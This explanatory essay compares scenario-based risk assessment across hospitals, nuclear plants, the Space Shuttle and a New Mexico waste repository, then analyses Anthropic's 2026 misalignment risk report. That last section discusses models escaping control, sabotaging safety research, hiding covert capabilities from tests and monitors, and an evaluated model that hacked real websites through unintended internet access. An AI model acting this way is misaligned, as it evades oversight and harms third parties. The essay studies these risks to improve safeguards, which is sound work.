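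Banks and insurers often summarise the bad end of the curve in one figure, and *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends two such figures for AI. Value at risk is the loss that the hospital will not exceed in, say, 99.9 per cent of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining 0.1 per cent. Value at risk is 10,000 records for the separate databases and 1,000 for the single one, so the single database looks safer by this measure. Expected shortfall is 10,000 records for the separate databases and 37,000 for the single one, so the separate databases look safer. Value at risk does not reflect the total breach because a chance of 0.04 per cent lies beyond its cut-off. This matters for AI if, as Perrier suggests, replacing a person with an AI system can lower the average loss while adding a small chance of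 an extreme one.

When a decision involves more than one kind of damage, the curve becomes a surface. Kaplan and Garrick give an example from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by train. For a 1,000-mile journey, the chance that at least one person receives the lowest dose in their table is about 1 in 85,000, and the chance that a thousand people do is practically the same. For a dose 10,000 times higher, the chances are about 1 in 110,000 for one person and 1 in 1.4 million for a thousand. Almost any release reaches many people, but very high doses usually reach few, and a single expected dose would not show this difference.

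A single curve doesn't show how sure the analysts are of it. Kaplan and Garrick therefore use a family of curves, each with a level of confidence attached. On the 90 per cent curve, the analyst is 90 per cent confident that damage of a given size or worse happens no more often than the curve shows. This is more detail than most managers want, and Kaplan and Garrick accept that analysts can reduce it to one number by deciding how bad each level of damage is and taking the average. They urge caution because doing so loses so much information. For the hospital, three or four points on the curve are probably enough.

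### Choosing a decision rule

The managers compare giving the agent full access, having staff approve each of its changes, and doing without an agent. Approval catches some of the agent's mistakes, but it also delays security updates, so in a year when the agent would have behaved well, a breach is more likely than with full access. Without an agent, updates are slower still, and the chance of a breach is 2.5 per cent in every scenario because the agent isn't running. A breach would cost $5 million.

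| | Weight | Full access | Staff approval | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as tested | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Takes more shortcuts | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Hijacked by outsiders | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Catch-all | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Total risk | | 1.62% | 1.72% | 2.5% |
| Yearly saving | | $600,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Saving minus expected cost of breaches | | $519,000 | $164,000 | −$125,000 |

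Four common rules give four different answers:

- A limit of 2 per cent on total risk allows full access and staff approval, and rejects having no agent.
- A limit of 0.10 on the risk within any scenario allows staff approval and no agent, and rejects full access because of the catch-all.
- Choosing the option with the best worst case leads to no agent.
- Choosing the highest expected benefit after costs leads to full access.

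The limit on the total uses everything the assessors know, but it is reliable only if the weights are. An option can also pass despite being terrible in a rare scenario. The limit within scenarios doesn't need weights, so it is useful when nobody trusts them, but it can reject an option because of a very unlikely scenario. The worst-case rule goes further and ignores likelihood altogether. Here it would require the hospital to accept a 2.5 per cent chance of a breach every year to avoid a scenario with a weight of 3 per cent.

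Kaplan and Garrick would use the fourth rule. They argue that no risk is acceptable on its own, since a rational person would take one only in return for something. Even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely, while a large risk may be worth taking for a large enough benefit. They would also consider what else the money could buy. Choosing staff approval over full access costs the hospital $355,000 a year after accounting for expected breach costs, and spending that sum on better backups or a second security officer might prevent more harm.

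But the fourth rule doesn't cap the risk. With these figures, it would still favour full access over staff approval if full access carried a total risk as high as 8.7 per cent, more than four times the limit. The hospital collects the savings while the patients lose their privacy, and adding the two together leaves out whether the patients agreed. Another reason for limits is that a regulator can enforce them without knowing what each hospital gains from its agent.

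Regulators do combine rules. For waste buried near the surface, the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *SSG-29 Near Surface Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* limits the dose to 0.3 millisieverts a year, or the risk to about 1 in 100,000 a year. The guide treats one scenario, people accidentally digging into the waste, separately and assumes it has happened, so a low chance of digging can't offset a very high dose. If people living nearby would receive less than 1 millisievert a year, the operator need not do more to prevent the digging or limit its effects. If they would receive more than 20 millisieverts a year, the operator has to consider another way of disposing of the waste.

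If the hospital applies both of its limits, only staff approval is left. Under the managers' weights, a breach is slightly more likely with staff approval (1.72 per cent) than with full access (1.62 per cent). Staff approval becomes safer once the catch-all's weight exceeds 3.8 per cent, which is too close to the managers' guess of 3 per cent for anyone to be sure of the difference. It is better seen as insurance against a wrong weight than as a way to reduce the estimated risk. The managers should decide whether that insurance is worth $355,000 a year, and the assessors shouldn't decide for them by reporting only the rule that favours one option.

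### Carrying ranges through the sum

Suppose the assessors can defend only a range for each weight:

| Scenario | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as tested | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| Takes more shortcuts | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Hijacked by outsiders | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Catch-all | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

They can't simply add up the highest contributions, because the highest weights sum to 1.28. To find the largest possible total for full access, they start with every weight at its lowest value, which uses up 0.78. They then hand out the remaining 0.22, beginning with the most dangerous scenario. The catch-all takes 0.07 and reaches its maximum, the hijacking scenario takes 0.08 and reaches its own, and the last 0.07 goes to shortcuts:

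(0.70 × 0.002) + (0.12 × 0.03) + (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.08 × 0.20) = 0.031

For the smallest total, they distribute the 0.22 in the opposite order, starting with the safest scenario, and get 0.0079. The total risk is between 0.8 and 3.1 per cent, and the limit falls within that range.

Using ranges for the conditional risks widens this range further. If the risk in the catch-all could be from 0.05 to 0.5, and each of the other three could be half or twice its figure in the table, the total runs from about 0.3 to 7 per cent.

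The top of that range assumes that every estimate is wrong in the bad direction at once, which is unlikely unless the errors share a cause. Drawing values at random from each range would give a narrower result. But the assessors would then have to say how likely each value is and which errors tend to occur together, and they used ranges because they didn't have that information.

### When the list is complete enough

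If the total risk could be above or below the limit, the assessment doesn't support a decision. This gives a practical test of whether a set of scenarios is complete. A 2018 review by Tosoni and colleagues found no consensus on what completeness means for repositories. *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2019) proposed that scenarios are complete enough when the remaining uncertainty about the risk is too small to change the decision.

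The analysts calculate the lowest and highest risk that their evidence allows. The analysis is complete enough if the whole range lies below the limit, which means the repository is safe, or above it, which means the repository is unsafe. If the limit falls inside the range, the analysts have more work to do. The Lewis panel had asked whether a missing accident could double the estimated risk of a reactor. By the newer test, doubling doesn't matter if the result is still far below the limit, but a much smaller change matters if the result is close to it.

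The paper applies this method to the Dessel repository. The model is a Bayesian network with nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow, cracks and concrete decay, and a scenario is one combination of their states. The risk is the probability that the radiation dose to the public exceeds a threshold. *Definition of the data for comprehensiveness in scenario analysis*, by Tosoni, Salo and colleagues (2020), lists the inputs. Most factors have two different sets of probabilities. For example, the chance of high water flow is 0.369 in one and 0.136 in the other, and the method allows every weighted average of the two.

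The dose depends on eight of the factors, which can combine in 576 ways. For each combination, the chance of exceeding the threshold comes from computer simulations. Many of the starting values are simple fractions such as a third or three-quarters, which suggests that each is based on only a few simulations.

In their February 2019 presentation *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio report that the risk could be anywhere from 0.03 to 99 per cent. Choosing the simulations adaptively, instead of spreading them evenly, narrowed the range by 16.4 per cent, to between 3.30 and 86 per cent. They stress that this was not an actual safety assessment, so the figures don't show whether the real site is safe, but they do illustrate how the test works. If the limit were 1 per cent, for example, the first range would be inconclusive because it includes the limit. The second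 range is still very wide, but it lies entirely above the limit, which would be enough to reject the design.

In a later study of the same site, *Dynamic Bayesian networks for modelling chemical degradation in concrete structures*, Hosseini, Roma and colleagues (2026) get much narrower ranges. They add the effect of climate change on the concrete and build a separate network for each of three emissions scenarios. They run each network 93 times with randomly drawn inputs and take the lowest and highest results as the range. With 93 runs, there is 95 per cent confidence that this range covers at least 95 per cent of the possible results. The chance of a dose above 1 millisievert a year is 0.6 to 0.7 per cent in 2030 and 1.0 to 1.1 per cent in 2100.

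Hosseini and colleagues varied only the probabilities for the climate and the chemical decay of the concrete. They held those for earthquakes, cracks, water flow and several other factors at single values. The range may therefore be narrow because they left most of their doubts out of the calculation, so it doesn't show that seven years of research had removed nearly all the uncertainty.

Their results are more useful for planning. They suggest that operators choose a trigger level and work out when the repository's risk would reach it. If the trigger were 1 per cent, the top of the range would pass it in 2090 with very high emissions and in 2100 with low ones. Operators could schedule inspections and repairs before then.

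The hospital's range of 0.8 to 3.1 per cent contains the 2 per cent limit, so its scenarios aren't complete enough, though they would be if the limit were 5 per cent. The managers could look for evidence that the catch-all's weight is at most 0.03 and the hijacking weight at most 0.06, which would bring the top of the range down to 1.9 per cent. They could also tighten the system's access rules. If that halved the conditional risk in those two scenarios, the top of the range would be 1.8 per cent, and the managers could approve the agent without learning more about the weights. Adding a safeguard is often quicker than gathering evidence when the missing knowledge is about futures nobody has described.

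The Dessel range covers only listed factors, so an assessor who uses the test also needs a catch-all scenario with its own range. Without one, the verdict will look more certain than it is.

### Errors that change the verdict

Assessors often treat linked scenarios as independent. Suppose they estimate the chance of shortcuts (0.12) and of a hijacking (0.05) separately, then multiply them to get a 0.006 chance of both in one year. If an agent that takes shortcuts is easier to hijack, the true figure might be 0.024. With a conditional risk of 0.35 when both happen, the total risk then rises from 1.75 to 2.15 per cent and crosses the limit. Perrier describes the same problem in workflows with several stages, where one failure can cause the next or an outside event can affect several stages together. Assessors can correct this by modelling the link, for example with a copula, which is a function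 that joins separate probability distributions and sets how strongly their extremes go together.

Links between hospitals matter even more. If 100 hospitals run the same agent and each has a total risk of 1.62 per cent, the expected number of breaches is 1.62 a year, however the hospitals are linked. If the hospitals' scenarios were independent, the chance of ten or more breaches in a year would be less than 1 in 100,000. But they all use the same model from the same supplier, so they could easily all be in the same scenario. In that case, the expected number of breaches is about ten in a year when the hijacking scenario holds and about twenty when the catch-all does, and the chance of ten or more is nearly 6 per cent. Each hospital's own table is the same in both cases, so a regulator or the supplier has to do this calculation.

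Another error is to hide a high-risk scenario in an average. Full access failed the limit of 0.10 on the risk within any one scenario because the catch-all has a conditional risk of 0.20. If somebody merges the catch-all with the shortcuts scenario and calls the result "unexpected behaviour", the merged scenario has a weight of 0.15 and a conditional risk of 0.064. The total risk is still 1.62 per cent, but full access now passes both limits. The managers can prevent this by settling the list of scenarios before anyone calculates a result, and by asking for the highest conditional risk in the original table.

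The most tempting error is to adjust the weights until the total meets the limit. Suppose the assessors first give the catch-all a weight of 10 per cent and get a total of 2.9 per cent. Somebody asks them to reconsider, and they settle on 5 per cent, which brings the total to 1.999 per cent. They may be sincere at each step, but everybody already knew from the crossing point which weight would be enough. Calculating the crossing point helps assessors judge a weight, but it also makes the weight easier to manipulate.

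A team can wrongly approve an agent without any dishonesty if it rechecks its work only when the result is bad. Suppose the agent should fail, but each fresh estimate has a 30 per cent chance of falling below the limit by luck. A team that makes up to three attempts and stops at the first pass will approve the agent 66 per cent of the time. The assessors should therefore record the weights and the reasons for them before anyone works out the total or the crossing point. They should make later changes only in response to new evidence, and record the date and the totals before and after each change. They should also recheck results that pass in the same way as results that fail.

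## How past assessments compared with what happened

One year of results is not enough to test the hospital's figure of 5.87 per cent, because a year with an injured patient and a year without one are both consistent with it. A test needs many years or many similar systems. Nuclear reactors and space rockets have been in use long enough for a rough test, and an accident at a waste repository left a detailed record of how one assessment failed. Assessors who put the risk too low may have misjudged a scenario's weight or its conditional risk, or left the scenario out.

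### Counting reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers call their version of the method probabilistic risk assessment. Its usual result is the core-damage frequency, the average number of times per reactor per year that an accident seriously damages the fuel. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, collects recent estimates for 61 American reactors. They range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000, the same as the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for a core melt.

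Other analysts simply divide the number of accidents by the years of operation, and they get higher figures:

| What they count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The same, without the questionable cases | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Only Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
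| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

The highest rate, eight times the lowest, comes from an analyst who narrowed the count to Fukushima's type of reactor after the accident there, which guarantees a high figure. Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three depends on the question. Three is right for calculating the average number of damaged reactors. But one tsunami struck all three, so counting them as independent accidents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The same is true of counting a hundred hospitals separately when they all run the same agent.

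Siu and colleagues object to all these rates because the calculations treat reactors as alike and unchanging. Estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of 20, and operators have improved their plants since the early accidents. Siu and colleagues consider the rates too coarse for regulating any particular plant, but they accept that analysts should re-examine their models if the models' estimates differ greatly from these rates.

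This objection is good when deciding whether to license one plant, but it is a weaker defence of the estimates as a group. Even if reactors are very different, their total number of accidents should be close to the sum of their separate estimates. If every reactor in the world had a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of three or more independent accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4 per cent. The world's reactors have therefore probably been more dangerous on average than the American median. The American record is much less informative. At the same rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 American reactor-years is 17 per cent, so Three Mile Island doesn't show that the American estimates are too low.

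The accident record can't test the claims for new designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who calls two manufacturers' figures misleading. Areva claimed one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse claimed about one in two million for its AP1000. Ramana compares these figures with five severely damaged reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years, but none of the five was an EPR or an AP1000. At Areva's rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.01 accidents.

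A reader might think there is a 1 per cent chance that Areva's analysis is flawed, and would use the historical rate of 1 in 5,000 if it were. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, that reader should put the risk at about 1 in 380,000, four times Areva's figure.

### Which reactor accidents were on the list

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2014), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compare the core-melt frequency calculated in the *Reactor Safety Study*, one in 20,000 reactor-years, with the record of the three best-known accidents. The three accidents give a rate of one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's figure. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the study's figure. Benjamin and his colleagues conclude that the true risk when the study appeared was four to ten times what it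 had calculated.

The three accidents exposed different faults:

- **Three Mile Island (1979).** The study had found that small leaks could matter more than the large pipe breaks that engineers designed for, and that human error was important. The accident involved both. But the control room's instruments didn't show the operators what was wrong, and the study had left this out when it estimated the chance that emergency cooling would fail. The type of accident was on the list with too low a conditional probability.
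- **Chernobyl (1986).** The operators took harmful actions that nobody required of them. Analysts at the time modelled people failing to do something, but actions of this kind were outside the scope of their work, so the scenario was missing.
- **Fukushima (2011).** The study had considered tsunamis and judged the risk negligible, because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. The scenario was on the list, but its assigned risk depended on somebody having predicted the largest wave correctly.

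Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a core melt from a known risk. That gives one such melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. The match depends on how they classify this single accident. They acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk, which would reduce the count to zero.

After 2011, critics complained that reactor assessments hadn't predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues reply that an assessment doesn't make predictions. Somebody who knows that seven is the most likely total on two dice isn't wrong when the dice show twelve. This reply holds only if assessors had listed the accident with a defensible probability, rather than leaving it out or dismissing it. Siu and colleagues themselves rate the methods for tsunamis as less mature than those for failures inside a plant.

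Fire is another scenario that assessors had listed but underrated. Siu and colleagues call the *Reactor Safety Study*'s analysis of the Browns Ferry fire cursory. Later studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants used detailed fire models, and analysts now regard fire as a hazard that can contribute significantly to a plant's risk.

The parts of the assessments that analysts could check by counting have mostly been accurate. The NRC compared the assumed failure rates of pumps, valves and other components with operating records and found general agreement. Early assessors relied on expert judgement to estimate how often accidents would start, and their estimates were too high. If the overall estimate was still too low, the error was probably in the analysis of what happened after an accident started, in the treatment of hazards that struck several systems together, or in the omission of some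 scenarios.

### The Space Shuttle before and after its accidents

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. When the shuttles began flying, managers put the chance of losing one at 1 in 100,000 per flight and engineers put it at about 1 in 100, according to the space-history site collectSPACE. A NASA official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000. These official figures aren't a test of the scenario method, because NASA had relied on careful design and engineering judgement instead of quantitative risk analysis.

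A single accident was still enough to discredit the managers:

| Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% |

The loss of *Challenger* made the managers' figure practically untenable but didn't show whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. NASA later tried to settle this with a model. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the agency's latest risk assessment, which reflected 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at earlier dates. According to collectSPACE, the calculated risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

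Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights, because nobody had yet dealt with its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40 per cent. After NASA later had to stop using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, more debris hit the shuttles and the risk rose by about 80 per cent. Changes after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 lowered it by about 35 per cent. Over the whole programme, the risk fell almost tenfold.

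Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the space shuttle's risk without the lessons of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents to find out how much an earlier assessment would have missed. They found that just before the *Challenger* accident, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given. *Challenger* was lost when hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster rocket and ruptured the fuel tank. *Columbia* was lost when foam from the tank punctured a wing, which let in hot gas on the way back to Earth. Benjamin and colleagues call both causes underappreciated rather than unknown. In each accident, one part of the vehicle damaged another, which tests of separate parts tend not to reveal.

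The factor of five is less certain than it seems. For the two causes, Benjamin and colleagues used the low probabilities that NASA assigned after fixing the faults, and nobody knows what probabilities an analyst would have assigned in 1985. The retrospective risk is also a model estimate. If it was correct, NASA had only a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or the model is somewhat too pessimistic. According to the Los Angeles Times, a study soon after *Challenger* put the risk at 1 in 78, which is close to the programme's final record of two losses in 135 flights.

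Dividing the retrospective estimate of 1 in 10 by five still gives 1 in 50. So a detailed assessment that underrated both of the causes that later destroyed shuttles would have put the risk at 2,000 times the managers' figure.

The statistics are better for uncrewed rockets, which failed in 390 of 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of three rocket families with the rates they attributed to known risks. The early rate was about ten times the known-risk rate for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, about three times for the American Atlas, and about equal for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced its unreliable parts. Total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed the causes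 that failures revealed.

These ratios can serve as a rough check on the catch-all. In the hospital's table before the April surprise, the total risk was only 1.3 times the contribution of the named scenarios. A ratio that low would be more appropriate for a Delta rocket than for a first-generation AI agent. But the managers shouldn't assign all of the missing risk to the catch-all, because the rocket ratios also include known causes that engineers had underrated.

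### The drum in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores waste from American nuclear weapons production in a deep salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Late on 14 February 2014, one of its drums burst. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *2014 Radiological Event at the WIPP* attributes the release to a heat-producing reaction between nitrate salts in the waste and an organic absorbent, cat litter, used instead of an inorganic one. Nobody was underground, but 21 workers on the surface received low doses of radiation. Government Technology's *2014 Nuclear Accident in New Mexico Ranks Among Costliest in US History* reports that the drum contaminated 35 per cent of the underground area and that the long-term cost could exceed $2 billion.

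The Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), the first report of the official investigation, reports that the assessors had listed more than 650 scenarios. One was a deflagration, or rapid burning, inside a waste container, which is close to what happened. The assessors grouped the 650 into about 150 representative scenarios, and those into seven "design-basis accidents", which determined whether the plant needed equipment of the highest safety class. None of the seven applied when the underground was unoccupied. An earlier version of the assessment had 22 design-basis accidents, and the investigators found no clear justification for removing the other 15.

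The plant's operators considered a large underground release from a roof fall, but assumed that regular roof inspections would prevent it. They therefore didn't count the air filters as safety equipment, and the dampers on a duct that bypassed the filters didn't have to meet the nuclear industry's standard. Each of the two main filter stages let through at most one particle in 2,000, so together they should have let through at most one in four million. The investigators estimated that about one in 200 of the airborne particles got out, because contaminated air leaked past the closed dampers. By that estimate, anyone who had assessed this scenario from the filters alone would have expected a release about 20,000 times too small.

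The assessors did better on the size of the release, since the calculations behind their scenarios had allowed for larger releases. The main failure was in screening, because they had considered something close to the accident, but cutting the list from 650 scenarios to seven removed any requirement to prepare for it. A catch-all scenario could have covered the unexpected chemistry, but it wouldn't have restored the accidents removed by screening.

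A crude calculation would have given a useful warning. CEMRC, a local monitoring centre, notes in its *Annual Report 2014* that this was the first airborne release in 15 years of operation. Kaplan and Garrick's method of counting years without a surprise would have put the chance of a first release at roughly 3 per cent a year, which is hard to reconcile with treating the filters as optional for safety. Because the accident happened during operations, it does not test the calculations of how buried waste will behave over thousands of years.

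### Garrick's view in 2018

In his conference address *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (2018), B. John Garrick said that incompleteness was the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stood out above all others. He and Kaplan had proposed the "other" category 37 years earlier. He blamed much of the problem on practice, arguing that analysts know how to do more complete assessments but don't do them because regulations don't require it and too many decision-makers are satisfied with compliance.

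He wanted reactor assessments to include:

- a model of recovery, with the timing of each chance to stop an accident from getting worse
- explicit figures for uncertainty
- earthquakes, floods and other external events, as part of the main model
- accidents that affect several reactors or cut off electricity, communications and access to the site
- sabotage and terrorist attacks

He also supported computer simulations that follow the plant and its operators through time, which standard event trees do poorly. He said cooling failed at Fukushima's first reactor because people didn't fully understand how its valves would behave under degraded conditions.

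These remedies fit the reactor accidents well. Simulating the operators would address Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and several of the other remedies would address Fukushima. The remedies fit New Mexico less well, because a longer list doesn't help if somebody later removes the important entries. They also deal mostly with scenarios that analysts can already describe. Garrick didn't include the "other" category among his remedies, although even the fullest assessment he proposed would need one.

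### Why the record is hard to read

Assessments change the risks they measure. In the mid-1990s, estimates implied about a 1 in 100 chance each year of a core-damage accident somewhere among America's nuclear plants. Siu and colleagues give a later figure of about 1 in 200, and they attribute the drop to both plant improvements and better modelling. When an assessment leads an operator to fix a fault and no accident follows, the original estimate can look too high even if it was right. When engineers redesign a system after an accident, the old failure rate can overstate the present risk.

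*Challenger* and the New Mexico drum are in the literature because something went wrong, so they can show how assessments fail but not how often. The reactor and rocket figures are more useful because they include the systems that worked. They support a suspicion that early risk estimates for a new technology tend to be too low, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, but they don't justify multiplying every estimate by such a factor, since the estimate for Delta needed almost no correction.

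Successes are harder to find. Around 1990, a French study found that in some conditions a reactor that is shut down or running at low power can be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power. The NRC then commissioned similar studies of two American plants, and assessors in many countries now include shutdown and low-power operation. Here analysts added an important scenario because of a calculation rather than an accident, but nobody can count the accidents this may have prevented.

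## How AI developers and reviewers apply the procedure

AI developers can't yet check their estimates of catastrophic risk against a record of accidents, so for now outsiders can judge an estimate only by the reasoning and evidence behind it. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example of a risk report, a document in which an AI developer states and argues for its estimate of the risk from its models. Anthropic assesses three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is closest to the scenario procedure because Anthropic writes the total harm there as a sum of separate parts.

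### What Anthropic set out to estimate

The assessment estimates the expected catastrophic harm from "misaligned computations" that remains after safeguards. According to the definition quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow. The assessment covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 and focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2.

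Much of this framing is careful, since Anthropic names the models, the date and the kind of harm, and considers two alternatives. Its February report, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), defined marginal risk as what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as what the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Both measures are useful because, if five developers each add a little to a large shared risk, each can report a low marginal figure.

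The two ratings measure different things, however, because Anthropic changed which harms it counted between the two reports. In February, it counted harm that a model caused inadvertently, including through innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. The August definition excludes honest mistakes.

Mowshowitz thinks the exclusion leaves out much of the danger. He cites the failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his view, most of the harm there was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

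### How the parts add up

Anthropic divides the total into three parts:

total harm = harm through eight listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

The first two parts cover only misalignment that emerges naturally in training. The third covers misalignment that a person or another AI model introduces on purpose. The eight pathways fall into four groups: interfering with safety research, helping future misaligned models, escaping control, and causing harm inside other AI companies or governments. A catch-all covers any unlisted pathways.

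Anthropic then divides the harm through the listed pathways by type of misalignment. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

likelihood × harm if present × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

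Its ratings for these factors are verbal:

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if present | Share safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low (one rating for likelihood and harm) | Same rating | Low |

The likelihood acts as a weight, and the other two factors together make up the conditional risk. One model could have all three types at once, so their likelihoods needn't sum to 1. The likelihood of known misalignment alone is nearly 1.

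The sum can still be correct, because Anthropic sorts individual computations, each of which belongs to one type, and expected harms add up even when their causes occur together. As with the sum for Yucca Mountain, however, this holds only if one cause doesn't change the harm from another. That condition could fail if, for example, staff who are used to a model's harmless shortcuts overlook something worse.

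The eight pathways also overlap, since a model could use the same piece of code to interfere with safety research and to help a future model. One therefore cannot simply add up Anthropic's separate assessments of each pathway.

### What the missing rating can hide

Suppose somebody replaced the ratings with numbers, measuring harm on a scale where 1 is a full catastrophe. These figures are invented:

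- Known misalignment is certain, would do harm of 0.001, and safeguards fail to prevent a fifth of it. It contributes 0.0002.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment has a likelihood and harm that multiply to 0.001, and safeguards again fail to prevent a fifth. It also contributes 0.0002.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment has a likelihood of 0.01, and safeguards fail to prevent 0.4 of the harm. Its contribution is 0.004 times the harm if present, the factor with no rating.

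If that harm is 1, the total is 0.0044, and pervasive misalignment accounts for 91 per cent of it. If the harm is 0.1, the total is 0.0008. Anthropic may have left the factor unrated because the harm could be extreme, which would be a cautious choice, but the assessment would then depend almost entirely on the likelihood being very low.

Anthropic concludes from four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current models' alignment each suggest that it is "unlikely". A review of the training process and experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

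Several modest arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Starting from even odds, four independent arguments that each divide the odds by three would reduce the probability to 1.2 per cent. If all four depended on the same assumption, so that the last three added nothing to the first, the probability would be 25 per cent.

Anthropic's arguments share the assumption that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring meant to catch it. The good behaviour of earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed bad behaviour.

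The evidence for the assumption is that the models do poorly at tasks such as disguising their actions or reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz finds the conclusion plausible for now but points out that the evidence comes from tests, and a model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among the report's limitations and accepts that many of the report's other claims would fail if the assumption were wrong.

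The shared assumption also makes the factors depend on each other. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they do, unknown pervasive misalignment might have a likelihood of 0.1, and safeguards might fail to prevent 0.9 of the harm. If they don't, the figures are 0.001 and 0.2. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages gives 0.0029. Multiplying the factors within each case and then averaging the results gives 0.0092, about three times as much. Anthropic could avoid this error by making "the models have strong covert capabilities" a scenario with its own weight and judging every other factor on the assumption that the scenario holds.

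### Whether the safeguards would catch it

To estimate the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, assessors have to suppose that the misalignment exists. Anthropic calls mitigation of unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz disagrees, because misalignment that remained unknown despite being pervasive would already have escaped training, testing and monitoring. Assessors who suppose it exists must also suppose that these methods have failed, and should give less credit to any safeguard that depends on them.

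Anthropic is more confident about the other two types. For reversible harm from models used inside the company, its argument has four steps. A misaligned model would probably need many attempts, many of those would happen where Anthropic monitors, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. The four steps may be unlikely to all hold even if each is likely. If each had a probability of 0.8, given the steps before it, the probability that all four hold would be 41 per cent.

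The argument is strong mainly because the attempts are repeated. If monitoring has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it has an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one in 20. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice such attempts, and cites an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. The evaluation included three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered the problem only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

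If each of those runs had independently had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting somebody, the chance that nobody would notice would have been less than one in a million. The runs were clearly not independent. A single gap in monitoring can hide any number of attempts, so Anthropic should estimate the chance of such a gap before counting attempts. In most of these runs, however, the model had an open connection and didn't misuse it, and staff might have noticed sooner if there had been more than three break-ins.

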